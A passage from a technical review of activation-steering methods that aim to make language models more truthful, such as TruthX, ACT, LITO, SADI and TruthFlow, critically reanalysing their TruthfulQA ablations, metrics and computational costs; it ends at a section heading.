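The score is still rising at 1.0, the highest strength tested, so the best strength could be higher. More surprisingly, a tenth of that strength already gives 59% of the gain. Many of the model's false answers must have been easy to change, which fits the idea that a slight shift toward more careful answers is enough to produce much of the improvement.

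### The evidence for two separate spaces

Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured MC1 on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Version | MC1 (%) | Gain over no edit |
|---|---|---|
| Full TruthX | 54.22 | 19.6 |
| No editing loss | 45.41 | 10.8 |
| Addition in place of attention | 44.19 | 9.6 |
| No semantic space | 43.70 | 9.1 |
| Training on all tokens, not only shared ones | 41.62 | 7.0 |
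| No contrastive losses | 34.64 | 0.0 |

Every component seems to matter, but the losses can't be read as shares of the gain. The losses from removing each of the four components in the middle rows add up to 42 points, more than twice what the full method gains. The edit's size may also differ between versions, because TruthX doesn't rescale $\delta$ to length one as ITI does, and Zhang and colleagues don't report whether they retuned the strength for each version.

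This matters most for the last row, where MC2 without the contrastive losses was 51.29, almost the same as the unedited model's 51.31. No other loss pushes the averages for true and false answers apart in the latent space, so $\delta$ was probably tiny. A stronger edit along the same direction might have worked.

The choice of training tokens had a larger effect than the semantic space. Training on all the tokens instead of only the shared ones lowered the score by 12.6 points, while removing the semantic space lowered it by 10.5. Token positions also mattered for Truth Forest and Non-Linear ITI. The paper doesn't test a plain mean difference computed from the same shared tokens and applied to the same ten modules, which would be the most informative experiment here. Without it, we can't rule out that some of TruthX's lead over ITI comes from better training tokens and a better choice of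 modules, neither of which needs an autoencoder.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether truth and meaning are separate by shifting the semantic vector along the difference between its true and false means. MC1 stayed at 34.64 and MC2 at 51.31, and they conclude that editing in the semantic space doesn't affect truthfulness. But the semantic loss pulls the true and false versions of each token together, so the two means should almost coincide, and the edit may have had no effect because it was close to zero.

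Editing in the semantic space left MC2 unchanged to two decimal places, but in another test, many answers generated with an edit in that space had much higher perplexity, with repeated or strange tokens. It's hard to see how the same edit could do both, so the two tests may have used shifts of different sizes.

They also plotted latent vectors from validation questions with t-SNE. True and false answers overlapped in the semantic space and formed separate groups in the truthful space, which suggests that what the encoders learned carries over to new questions. The semantic vectors may still contain information about truth, since it could easily be invisible in a two-dimensional plot. One could test the separation by training a new classifier to predict truth from the semantic vectors and another to identify the token from the truthful vectors. Both would fail if the spaces were cleanly separate.

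The truthful space seems to need few dimensions. Reducing the latent vectors from 1,024 numbers to 64 lowered True\*Info only from 65.5 to 63.6, and 512 numbers gave the highest score, 67.3. The truthfulness loss pulls all true answers toward each other and all false answers toward each other, and one axis is enough to represent these two groups. Neither random shifts in the truthful space nor random shifts at right angles to $\delta$ changed MC1 much. TruthX therefore gives little support to the idea that an edit needs several directions.

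An experiment across models is another reason to be careful with MC1. An autoencoder trained on one model often works on close relatives. The one trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat raised Vicuna's MC1 by 13.5 points, nearly as much as Vicuna's own autoencoder did. Between unrelated models it usually does harm, as one would expect, since their coordinates don't correspond. But Baichuan2-7B-Chat's autoencoder lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 all the way to 6.24%.

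Random guessing would score about 20% on MC1, because each question has one best answer and about four false ones. An edit that merely confused the model should have put MC1 near 20%. This one systematically favoured the false answers, although nobody had trained it to work in Llama's coordinates. It probably pushed on some feature of the wording that differs between TruthfulQA's true and false answers. If an accidental edit can lower MC1 by 28 points, wording could also account for part of a deliberate edit's 20-point gain.

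### Running the edit backwards

Subtracting the edit instead of adding it makes Llama-2-7B-Chat much less truthful. MC1 falls from 34.6 to 15.5 and True\*Info from 31.9 to 7.7. The answers remain fluent, and Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that a single vector controls truthfulness.

The false answers from the reversed edit are mostly whimsical fiction, though. Asked what type of animal it is, the model answers that it is a dragon. In other answers, veins look blue because unicorns secretly power them, and someone who picks up a penny will travel to a magical land of pennies and rainbows. The false answers in the training data are mostly common misconceptions, such as the claim that people can learn languages in their sleep. If the direction ran from misconceptions to facts, we would expect the reversed edit to produce more misconceptions, so the direction seems to run at least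 partly from playful invention to sober, literal prose.

The normal edit often makes answers longer and more hedged. It improves the answer that an apple a day has proven health benefits by adding that the evidence isn't conclusive. But it worsens the correct advice to report a missing person as soon as possible, replacing it with the answer that there is no specific time and that it depends on the circumstances. It doesn't correct the false explanation that veins look blue because the blood in them is rich in oxygen.

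A more careful tone helps on TruthfulQA, where many questions tend to elicit confident mistakes, but it can't supply facts the model hasn't learned. Zhang and colleagues state that TruthX is only meant to bring out knowledge already in the model.

### Training data and running cost

TruthX uses 408 questions for each half of the cross-validation, three quarters for training and one quarter for validation. With only 40 questions, 30 for training and ten for validation, it still reached a True\*Info of 63.8 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 65.8 for the full 408, averaged over three runs.

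This is impressive for a network with about 36 million weights, even though each question provides activations from several tokens and 64 modules. Thirty questions also cover so little that a network can't learn much from them about which claims are true, but they may be enough for it to learn how TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ in manner.

The paper doesn't report training time or how much the edit slows down generation. File sizes in ICTNLP's ready-to-use release, *Llama-2-7b-chat-TruthX*, allow a rough estimate of the overhead. The autoencoder file is 143 MB, compared with about 13.5 GB for the language model. This matches the size of a single autoencoder with the published dimensions, stored at four bytes per weight, so all the modules probably share one. Unlike the bias terms in the ITI release, the autoencoder is a separate network that has to run during generation, although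 ICTNLP describes the edit as baked in.

For each token, TruthX runs both encoders once and the decoder twice in each of ten modules, which adds about half a billion multiplications, or roughly 7% of the language model's own computation. The actual slowdown could be larger because the extra steps must run one after another. ICTNLP's repository provides trained weights and instructions for inference and evaluation but lists no script for training a new autoencoder, so applying TruthX to another model family would require some reimplementation.

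### Later ways to separate truth from other features

Several methods from 2025 pursue the same goal with simpler tools. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) also deals with the overlap between truth and tone, but it aims to change a model's style without making its answers less truthful. In each relevant attention head, it computes one mean difference between stylised and ordinary text and another between truthful and untruthful text. It then constructs orthogonal subspaces for style and truth, so that an edit in one should not affect the other, and adjusts the strength of the edit for each token.

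This needs no trained encoder, and the separation is geometrically exact by construction. However, orthogonal directions can still affect the same behaviour, because later layers can combine them. TruthX's separation could be more flexible, but it depends on what the encoders learn.

*One SPACE to Rule Them All* (2025) looks for overlap instead of trying to remove it. It identifies one subspace for factuality (agreement with the real world) and another for faithfulness (agreement with the text the model was given), then edits the region they share to try to reduce both kinds of error at once.

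*TruthFlow* (2025) also uses a trained network, but to predict one edit per question. For each training question, it subtracts the average activation on incorrect answers from the average on correct ones. It then trains a flow model, a type of generative network, to predict this difference from the activation at the question's last token. TruthFlow adds the predicted vector at every token position in one layer, so the edit stays the same throughout an answer, whereas TruthX computes a new one for every token.

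The researchers found that these differences contain a lot of information about the particular question as well as about truth, so they project the vectors onto a truth-related subspace to remove the question-specific information. TruthX uses its semantic encoder for a similar purpose.

*REAL* (2025), a method for choosing where to edit, lists TruthX at an MC1 of 31.5 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, only three points above the unedited model.

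## Clustering questions and scaling strength with a probe

TruthX uses a network with about 36 million weights to give each token its own edit. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) varies the edit using only linear probes like those in ITI. Its method, ACT, sorts the training questions into clusters and trains separate probes on each cluster. It also pushes an activation harder when a probe rates it as less truthful. In the paper's ablation, the clusters account for about two thirds of the improvement and the varying strength for about a tenth.

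### Sorting questions by how their answers differ

For each training question $i$, ACT averages the activations at the last token of the true answers, does the same for the false answers, and subtracts:

$$d_i = \bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}$$

This is ITI's mean difference for a single question, computed from about three true and four false answers. ACT then groups the questions with K-means, which starts with $C$ centres, then repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors until the groups stop changing. The main experiments use three clusters. The pseudocode clusters the questions only once, so a question belongs to the same cluster in every head.

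The idea came from a t-SNE plot of the difference vectors for six of TruthfulQA's 38 categories. Vectors for questions that invite confusion between people or things with similar names lay close together, while those for logical falsehoods and "indexical errors" formed different patterns. The answer to an indexical question, such as what time it is, depends on who is asking, where or when. Wang and colleagues conclude that different kinds of hallucination need different edits.

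The plot may have a simpler explanation, which is that the difference at the last token depends on the form of the answers, whatever caused the model's mistake. When a question asks for a surname, the true and false answers are both likely to end in names. When it asks for the time, a false answer may end in a number and a true one in an admission that the model can't know. This explanation would fit the question-specific information that TruthFlow found in similar vectors.

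### One set of probes per cluster

Within each cluster, ACT trains probes and ranks heads as ITI does, then keeps the 24 best heads. Three clusters therefore give 72 head-direction pairs. These pairs cover between 24 different heads, if every cluster selects the same ones, and 72, if the selections don't overlap.

These rankings are noisier than ITI's. Half of TruthfulQA gives about 2,900 labelled answers, so an average cluster has just under 1,000, of which about 200 are for validation. An accuracy of 80% measured on 200 answers has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so the top 24 of 1,024 heads will include some that scored highly by chance.

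ACT uses the probe's weights as the direction, though its formula also allows the mean difference. It's a little surprising that Wang and colleagues didn't choose the mean difference for their main experiments, since it gained almost three times as much as the probe's weights when Li and colleagues compared the two.

### Strength from the probe's estimate

If $p$ is the probe's estimate that the current activation is truthful, ACT multiplies the direction by

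$$\alpha\,(1 - p + \beta)$$

A high $p$ therefore means a small push. The constant $\beta$ sets a minimum, so even an activation with $p = 1$ moves by $\alpha\beta$. Wang and colleagues use $\alpha = 12$ and $\beta = 0$ when they train on half of TruthfulQA, and $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 0.1$ when they train on 40 questions.

| Setting | Multiplier at $p = 0.9$ | Multiplier at $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
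| Half of TruthfulQA | 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 | 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 |
| 40 questions | 15 × 0.2 = 3.0 | 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 |

With the larger training set, an activation that looks false is edited eight times as strongly as one that looks true. With only 40 training questions, the ratio is 4.5, which makes sense because probes trained on so little data are less reliable.

When $\beta = 0$ and the direction is the probe's own weight vector, the edit is $\alpha(1-p)\,\theta$. This is the kind of gradient step that Truth Forest avoided to keep its edit constant, but it takes little compute because computing a linear probe's gradient requires only the value of $p$.

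Two things could make $p$ a poor guide. ACT trains its probes on the last token of finished answers but applies them at every token of an unfinished one, which may not yet contain a claim to judge. Edits in early layers also change the residual stream that later heads take as input. If those edits raise $p$ in the later heads, ACT pushes those heads less. That may be desirable, but a high $p$ then no longer shows that the model would have answered correctly without the edits.

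The printed formula also omits ITI's scaling by $\sigma$. Unless the code includes it, ACT's strength of 12 is not measured in standard deviations, so it can't be compared with ITI's 15 or 20.

### Every question gets every cluster's vector

One would expect the method to work out which cluster a new question belongs to and apply that cluster's edit. The paper describes no such step. In the printed formula, each selected head gets the sum over all the clusters:

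$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\left(\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \sum_{c=1}^{C} \alpha\,(1 - p_{c,l}^h + \beta)\,v_{c,l}^h\right)$$

Here $v_{c,l}^h$ is the direction from cluster $c$, or zero if the head isn't among that cluster's 24. This version puts the sum over clusters inside the brackets. Wang and colleagues print it outside, which must be a slip because it would add each head's normal output three times.

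Assigning a new question to a cluster would be difficult because K-means grouped the training questions by the difference between their true and false answers, and a new question has no labelled answers to subtract. One would need another model to predict the cluster from the question alone.

At constant strength, the sum over clusters is the same for every question. It's one fixed vector per head, like ITI's. How it differs from ITI's vector is easiest to see with mean differences in place of probe weights. Let $\bar{d}_c$ be the average difference vector in cluster $c$, which contains $n_c$ of the $n$ questions. The average over all questions is then

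$$\bar{d} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{n_c}{n}\,\bar{d}_c$$

If the three clusters are the same size, summing their averages gives exactly $3\bar{d}$, the original direction at three times the strength. If the sizes differ, small clusters count for more than they would in the overall average. This calculation doesn't hold exactly for probe weights, or for heads that only one cluster selects, but it shows that clustering may change little when the method adds all the vectors together.

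With adaptive strength, the mixture varies. Suppose the three probes in a head give $p$ values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Their vectors then get multipliers of 1.2, 9.6 and 6.0, so the cluster whose probe scores the activation as least truthful has the most influence. This could in principle be a soft way to choose a cluster, but two of the three probes were not trained on questions of the relevant kind, and a low $p$ from either might only mean that the activation is unfamiliar.

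### Which part produced the gain

The paper's ablation tests all the combinations on LLaMA-7B. The version with one direction at constant strength is ITI with probe weights.

| Version | True (%) | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.0 | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| One direction, constant strength | 29.3 | 27.6 | 27.7 |
| One direction, adaptive strength | 31.3 | 29.7 | 28.3 |
| Clustered directions, constant strength | 54.0 | 40.4 | 28.6 |
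| Clustered directions, adaptive strength (ACT) | 58.0 | 42.3 | 28.8 |

The full method raises True\*Info by 19.2 points. Editing with one direction at constant strength accounts for 4.5 of them. Clustering adds 12.8 points at constant strength and 12.6 at adaptive strength. Adaptive strength adds 2.1 points with one direction and 1.9 with clustered directions.

A gain of two points is small for this metric. In Truth Forest's experiments, ITI's True\*Info had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and ACT's ablation includes no measure of spread. Adaptive strength improves every score in both comparisons, which is mildly encouraging, although the scores are far from independent.

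Adaptive strength helps slightly less with several cluster vectors than with a single direction, though it should help more if the probes were matching vectors to questions. Most of ACT's improvement over a single direction also appears in the constant-strength version, which by the printed formula applies the same edit to every question. So there's little sign here that the improvement comes from customising edits for different hallucinations. Wang and colleagues also report that ACT improved True\*Info across all of TruthfulQA's categories, but a general push toward caution could do that too.

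Clustering hardly affects multiple-choice scores. At constant strength, it raises MC1 by 0.9 points, or about seven questions, but raises the share of generated answers rated true by nearly 25 points. The generated answers also become less informative. Dividing True\*Info by the truthfulness score gives 94% informative answers with the single direction and 75% with the clustered directions.

The combined score understates the effect of this drop because Wang and colleagues multiply the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, instead of checking whether each answer is both. If every uninformative answer is a truthful "I have no comment", which is probably close to the truth, then about 23.5% of answers are both true and informative with one direction, and about 28.8% with clustered directions. Clustering would then add about five points instead of 13, and the full method would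 gain about 11 points over no edit instead of 19.

### More edited heads or better directions?

Using three clusters allows up to three times as many edits, which alone could explain the gain. If the single-direction run also edited 24 heads, then at the same $\alpha$ the total length of the clustered edit across all heads would range from 1.7 times as large, if the clusters chose different heads, to 3 times as large, if they chose the same heads and their vectors were parallel. Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each direction they compared, but they report only one list of settings, which has 24 heads, and don't state how many ITI used.

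The full ACT method scores nearly 15 points higher than ITI's probe direction in the same experiments, with a slightly lower KL on ordinary text (0.24 against 0.27). This counts against the explanation that ACT wins only by changing the activations more strongly, which should produce a larger KL. Cross-entropy, the other measure of disturbance, is slightly less favourable to ACT, rising from 2.16 to 2.43 with ACT and to 2.36 with ITI.

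The KL argument has two weaknesses. ACT's KL of 0.24 is for the adaptive version, and the ablation doesn't include KL for clustered directions at constant strength, where most of the gain appears. Scaling by $1-p$ makes the edit smaller, perhaps by half on average. Since KL grows roughly with the square of a small edit, the constant version at the same $\alpha$ might have a KL several times as high. Wang and colleagues' ITI run also looks inefficient. With the probe direction, Li and colleagues gained 4.3 points at a KL of 0.06, while Wang and colleagues gained 4.5 points at 0.27. With the mean difference, Li and colleagues gained 11.8 points at 0.27, while Wang and colleagues gained 6.8 points at 0.79.

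ACT's lead over the original ITI results at a similar KL is therefore about seven points of gain, not 15. Even that comparison is rough, because OpenAI had retired the models behind GPT-judge. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned replacements from a newer model, davinci-002, and their scores for the same unedited model are about seven points lower.

The experiments with 40 questions offer some further evidence, because ACT makes 48 edits there (two clusters with 24 heads each), the same number as ITI in its usual setting. It still scores 39.1 on True\*Info, compared with 28.6 for ITI, and its KL is less than half as large (0.19 against 0.49). But here ACT reads the last 10% of each answer's tokens, not just the final one, and changes in reading position had large effects in Truth Forest and Non-Linear ITI. Perhaps this matters less here, since 10% of a short answer may be only a token or two.

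Those 40 questions also cast doubt on the idea that each cluster has to capture a type of hallucination. Some clusters had only one or two samples, which Wang and colleagues had to duplicate to train the probes. A probe trained on one question learns to separate that question's few true answers from its few false ones, so it can hardly learn a general pattern. Yet the method as a whole gained 16 points.

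Splitting the data may help partly by strengthening the effect of the penalty that standard logistic regression software usually puts on large weights. In Emneby and colleagues' formula for regression probes, this effect depends on $\lambda/n$. Training on a third of the examples triples this term and turns the probe toward the mean difference, which tends to be the better direction for editing. Adding three probes trained on different questions should also average out some of their quirks. But the shift toward the mean difference can't be the whole explanation, because the plain mean difference scored only 29.9 in the same experiments, ten points below the clustered directions.

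At constant strength, a fixed vector in each selected head scored ten points higher than the best fixed vector Wang and colleagues found with ITI's own procedure. Two controls would help explain why. One would use a single direction in 72 heads, tuned as thoroughly as ACT. The other would replace K-means with random groups of questions and change nothing else. If random groups also scored about 40, the benefit would come from splitting the data or from the extra edits, and the types of hallucination would not matter.

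### The time cost

In Wang and colleagues' timing test, ACT increased the running time from 18.16 to 18.53 minutes, or about 2%. For each token, 72 probes on vectors of 128 numbers require about 9,000 multiplications, and scaling the directions requires as many again, compared with around seven billion for the language model. Nearly all of the 2% is therefore presumably software overhead. The added arithmetic per token also doesn't grow with the length of the text, because the probes use only the current token.

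Clustered directions at constant strength could go into the bias terms and add no computation. A user who accepts 40.4 instead of 42.3 could therefore publish an ordinary edited model with no added code.

### What the 142% measures

The abstract reports a 142% improvement for LLaMA, which is the relative rise in the share of true answers, from 24.0% to 58.0%, whether or not those answers are informative. On True\*Info, which Wang and colleagues call their main metric, the rise is 83%. The abstract's other percentages also refer to truthfulness alone.

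| Model (7B) | True (%) | Relative gain | True\*Info (%) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24.0 → 58.0 | 142% | 23.1 → 42.3 | 83% |
| LLaMA 2 | 34.5 → 42.7 | 24% | 31.1 → 38.1 | 23% |
| Alpaca | 35.4 → 48.1 | 36% | 35.1 → 44.5 | 27% |
| Vicuna | 51.4 → 66.0 | 28% | 46.5 → 52.3 | 12% |
| LLaMA 2-Chat | 61.8 → 73.3 | 19% | 48.6 → 65.5 | 35% |

The same absolute gain is a larger relative gain for a model that starts low, and the original LLaMA starts lowest. In absolute terms, True\*Info rises by 19 points for LLaMA and 17 for LLaMA 2-Chat, but only six to nine for the other three models.

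The abstract understates the method's results only for LLaMA 2-Chat. Editing raises that model's share of informative answers from about 79% to 89%, so it isn't simply making the model more evasive. When asked what truth scientists try to cover up, the unedited model had no comment, while the edited one answered that there are no such truths. When asked whether defibrillation is recommended for a flatline, the unedited model said yes and the edited model correctly said no.

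However, ACT sometimes changes good answers, which an adaptive method should leave alone. When asked what time it is, the unedited chat model had no comment, but the edited model replied that it had no access to real-time information but could tell the user the current time in a particular location. On a question about a different Bernie, ACT also changed the false answer "Bernie Sanders" to "I have no comment", which improves the truthfulness score but tells the user nothing.

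Wang and colleagues also claim a 34% improvement in True\*Info over the best competing method on LLaMA-7B. That method, Mean-Centring, subtracts the average of all training activations from the average on the desired kind of text. Their table lists it with a True\*Info of 31.6 but a truthfulness of 29.0. One of these numbers must be wrong, because True\*Info is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, which can't exceed 100%. ITI's mean difference has the next highest True\*Info, 29.9. ACT beats it by 41%, so the error may have made ACT look slightly worse.

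### Larger models and few-shot prompts

With 40 training questions, ACT on LLaMA-7B scores about the same as putting the questions in the prompt (39.1 against 39.5). Doing both scores 46.6, while adding ITI to the prompt scores 39.4, which is no improvement. Li and colleagues had found a gain of about two points from combining ITI with prompting. The gain from adding ACT to the prompt is useful because someone with 40 labelled questions would normally try prompting first.

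Wang and colleagues say that activation editing alone does not scale well beyond 7B parameters. As models get larger, "I have no comment" becomes more common among the edited answers and informativeness drops. They note that this agrees with results Li and colleagues posted on GitHub. Their remedy is to combine ACT with few-shot prompting, which shows the model examples of answers before it has to write its own. They tested this on all four sizes of the original LLaMA, with these results:

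| Model with few-shot prompt | True (%) | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.2 → 54.2 | 39.5 → 46.6 | 35.1 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 51.3 → 67.0 | 43.4 → 46.0 | 39.1 → 41.4 |
| LLaMA-33B | 52.0 → 65.2 | 42.8 → 49.6 | 41.9 → 44.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 58.1 → 72.3 | 48.8 → 50.4 | 45.5 → 46.3 |

Every score improves at every size, but the gain in True\*Info is uneven. It is about seven points for the 7B and 33B models but only two or three for the 13B and 65B models, even though truthfulness rises by 11 to 16 points in all four. In the 65B model, the share of informative answers falls from about 84% to 70%, so prompting reduces the problem but does not remove it.

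If all uninformative answers again count as truthful, the share of answers that are both true and informative is about 42% in the 65B model and 36% in the 13B model, with or without ACT. In these two models, the edit would then have replaced false answers with refusals and added no correct information. By the same calculation, the 7B model gains five to six points and the 33B model about seven, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. MC1, which doesn't depend on how often a model declines to answer, rises by 0.4 to 2.3 points, or three to 19 questions.

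## Fitting the strength or direction of the edit to each question

ACT varies the strength of its edit but uses the same few vectors for every question. Several other methods choose the edit's strength, direction or location in the model for each question. Their designers argue that no single edit can suit questions as different as one about a superstition and one about two people with similar names. That's plausible, but more settings also give designers more chances to tune a method, so it can beat a fixed edit even if adapting to each question doesn't help.

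### Choosing among answers at several strengths

Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, applied ITI to Llama-2-7B-Chat at strengths from 5 to 25 and asked it real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset. The strengths that produced the right answer varied by question. For some questions, such as which flag is red and has a gold star, none of these strengths produced the right answer.

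Their method, LITO, therefore generates an answer at each of five strengths (5, 10, 15, 20 and 25) and chooses among them afterwards. For each answer, it averages the model's last-layer activations over the answer's tokens. It also computes the model's confidence in an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$, as the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sqrt[N]{\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

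An LSTM, a small network that processes a sequence one step at a time, takes in the five averages in order of strength and estimates the probability that each answer is correct. Among the answers with an estimate above 0.5, LITO returns the one with the highest confidence. If there are none, it outputs "I have no comment".

The LSTM trains on the model's own answers, which other models label as right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. ITI's probes train only on the reference answers, so they can't learn when this model answers incorrectly. LITO uses 3,000 training questions for each dataset with short answers, but only 408 for TruthfulQA.

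Treating the five answers as a sequence helps the classifier only slightly. A simpler network that judged each answer separately was 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points less accurate on the four datasets, and on TruthfulQA it had a higher F1 score, a measure that balances missed correct answers against false alarms. So most of the information the classifier uses is in the individual answers rather than in how they change with the strength of the edit.

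### How LITO's score treats declining

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues measure success with a truthfulness-accuracy (TA) score. If a share $a$ of the answers are correct and the model declines a share $r$ of the questions, then

$$\mathrm{TA} = \sqrt{(a + r)\,a}$$

Declining to answer counts as fully truthful but not as accurate, so replacing a wrong answer with "I have no comment" always raises the score. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly and never declines scores 40. A model that answers 20% correctly and declines the rest scores 45, even though it gives half as many correct answers.

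Most of LITO's gain seems to come from declining to answer. On Natural Questions, it raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's TA score from 29.2 to 38.8. If the unedited model never declined and LITO left its accuracy unchanged, declining about 22% of the questions would account for the whole rise. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that LITO loses some accuracy in exchange for truthfulness. The two GPT-2 models improved by 12 and 14 points on average, more than any of the Llama models. They were wrong most often, so declining could help them most.

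This may be a reasonable tradeoff for someone who prefers no answer to a wrong one. It is less convincing as evidence that different questions need different edit strengths, because a rule that picked strengths well should raise accuracy.

LITO also takes five times as long as ITI to produce an answer, and because it compares finished answers, it can't show the user anything until all five are complete. Its performance depends on the editing method it is used with. With representation engineering, an earlier method that adds one direction per layer, LITO lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's TA score on TruthfulQA from 42.6 to 39.1.

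### Multiplying the model's own activations

Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, get by with a single answer. Their method, SADI, computes the mean difference $D$ at the last token, as ITI does, but uses it only to decide where to edit. The $K$ elements with the largest differences get a 1 in a mask $M$, and all the others get a 0. The edit is then

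$$A' = A + \delta\,(A \odot M)$$

where $A$ contains the model's activations for the current question, $\delta$ is the strength and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Each selected element becomes $1+\delta$ times as large, and the rest stay as they are. The elements can be attention heads, neurons in the feed-forward networks or coordinates of the hidden states.

The size of SADI's edit depends on the question, since a very active head gets a large change and an inactive one gets none, but the multiplier is the same for every question. If the edit applies to heads or neurons at every token, multiplying the weights that act on their outputs by $1+\delta$ would give the same result with no extra computation at inference. SADI's edit would then amount to slightly different weights, whereas ITI's amounts to a new bias term. SADI is therefore adaptive only in the sense that any layer of the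 model is.

The multiplication also ignores the sign of the difference. Suppose an element averages 3 on true answers and 2 on false ones. A $\delta$ of 0.5 turns a 2 into a 3, as intended. But if the element averages −1 on true answers and −3 on false ones, the same $\delta$ turns a −3 into −4.5, which is further from the true average. SADI should therefore work best on elements whose activations are larger in magnitude on true answers than on false ones. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) also scales the model's own activations, but it computes a separate multiplier for each element and can suppress an element as well as amplify it.

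Wang and colleagues tested three versions of SADI on TruthfulQA, using Llama-2-7B-Chat with five examples in the prompt:

| Elements scaled | True (%) | Info (%) | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 99.5 | 66.5 | 33.4 |
| Attention heads | 77.7 | 98.5 | 76.6 | 35.9 |
| Neurons | 74.5 | 93.5 | 69.7 | 34.9 |
| Hidden states | 35.1 | 51.7 | 25.4 | 67.1 |

Scaling heads gains ten points on True\*Info with almost no loss of informativeness, which is a good result for such a simple edit. The hidden-state version is much stranger. It doubles MC1 and nearly halves the share of true answers. (Its True\*Info also doesn't fit the other columns. Their product is 18.2, not 25.4, while the other three rows agree.)

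The edit with the highest MC1 in Wang and colleagues' paper, by more than 30 points, leaves the model writing mostly false answers, so a high MC1 on its own is not evidence that an edited model will answer truthfully. To explain the high score, they suggest that hidden states may be particularly sensitive to multiple-choice formats.

### Predicting a correction from the question

*TruthFlow* uses a flow model to give each question $q$ its own vector. The model takes $h_q$, the activation at the question's last token, and learns to output $d_q$, the average activation on a correct answer minus the average on an incorrect one.

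TruthFlow uses flow matching to train a model that turns question activations into correction vectors. In flow matching, a network learns to move samples from one distribution to another in many small steps. Image generators use it to turn random noise into pictures.

Training starts from a straight line between the two:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,h_q + t\,d_q, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At $t=0$ the point is at the question's activation, and at $t=1$ it has reached the correction vector. Moving along this line at constant speed requires the velocity $d_q - h_q$. The network $v_\phi$ gets only the current point and the time $t$ as input, and learns to predict that velocity:

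$$\min_\phi \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert (d_q - h_q) - v_\phi(t, z_t) \big\rVert^2 \, dt$$

For a new question, the program starts at $h_q$ and takes small steps until $t=1$, using the network to find the direction of each step. The end point is the predicted correction $\hat{d}_q$.

TruthFlow takes 16 such steps and evaluates the network twice in each. For a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the network has about 110 million weights, so the 32 evaluations need around 3.5 billion multiplications. That is roughly half as many as a seven-billion-parameter model needs to produce one token, and TruthFlow does them only once per question. The network also uses about 440 MB of memory.

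TruthFlow always starts from $h_q$, so each question gets exactly one vector, unlike image generators, which can produce many different pictures because each run starts from different noise. An ordinary regression network could also predict one vector per question, in a single evaluation, but the paper doesn't test one.

The network also gets very little training. For four of the six language models, it is trained for only 75 updates (25 passes through 408 pairs in batches of 136), fewer than the 100 scheduled for raising the learning rate to its full value. Training on Llama 3 takes under three seconds. It would be a little surprising if a network of this size learned much about individual questions in that time, although it could easily learn what a typical correction looks like.

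### What TruthFlow's projection contributes

The predicted vector goes through one more step before the edit. The designers stack the training differences $d_q$ into a matrix and apply a singular value decomposition, which finds orthogonal directions and ranks them by how much of the vectors' total squared length they account for. TruthFlow keeps the part of the prediction that lies along the top $k$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$:

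$$\hat{d}_{\mathrm{proj}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle v_i, \hat{d}_q\rangle\, v_i$$

It then adds $\alpha\,\hat{d}_{\mathrm{proj}}$ to the activation of every token in one middle layer. The experiments use a $k$ between 10 and 20.

The designers conjecture that the top directions hold the information about truth, while the weaker ones mostly hold noise about the particular question. But the decomposition only finds directions in which the differences are large. If true and false answers often differ in how they begin or how much they hedge, the top directions could capture those features too. The average difference will also influence the top directions, because the designers don't subtract it first.

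The ablation gives these True\*Info scores on the test half of TruthfulQA:

| Version | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.33 | 47.97 |
| Predicted vector | 64.68 | 48.18 |
| Predicted vector with projection | 73.35 | 61.15 |

In Llama 3, the question-specific vector alone adds 0.2 points, which is less than one question out of 409, and the projection adds another 13. In Gemma 2, the vector adds 6.4 points and the projection another 8.7. The paper nevertheless describes the improvement without the projection as significant for both models.

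The Gemma result is easier to interpret because both versions use a strength of 1.5. For Llama 3, the strength is 1.0 without projection and 4.3 with it. The designers explain that projection changes the vector's length, and they set the unprojected strength to 1.0 because that vector should in theory already have the right size. Perhaps another strength would have worked better. The much higher strength needed with projection also suggests that most of Llama 3's predicted vector lay outside the top directions, and so did not closely resemble a typical difference between a true and a false answer.

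The biggest improvement in both models therefore comes from a step meant to discard information about the particular question, even though the method is based on question-specific corrections.

With the projection, TruthFlow raises True\*Info, as judged by GPT-4, in all six models tested. The gains are 15.0 points for Gemma 2, 13.2 for Llama 3 and 10.4 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only 1.3 for the 13B version of Llama 2 and 2.4 and 4.8 for two versions of Mistral 7B. Answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 also become more informative, so TruthFlow isn't just making these models evasive. In one example, the unedited Llama 3 names Georgia as the state that produces the most peaches and the edited model correctly names California, which greater caution alone wouldn't explain.

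The size of these gains is uncertain, though, because the layer, the strength, $k$ and the number of training passes all vary between models, and the paper describes a training half and a test half but no validation set. On Llama 3, the other four layers tested scored between 7 and 17 points lower than the one in the main results. If that layer was chosen by its score on the test questions, some of that lead is probably luck.

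### Choosing the heads as well as the direction

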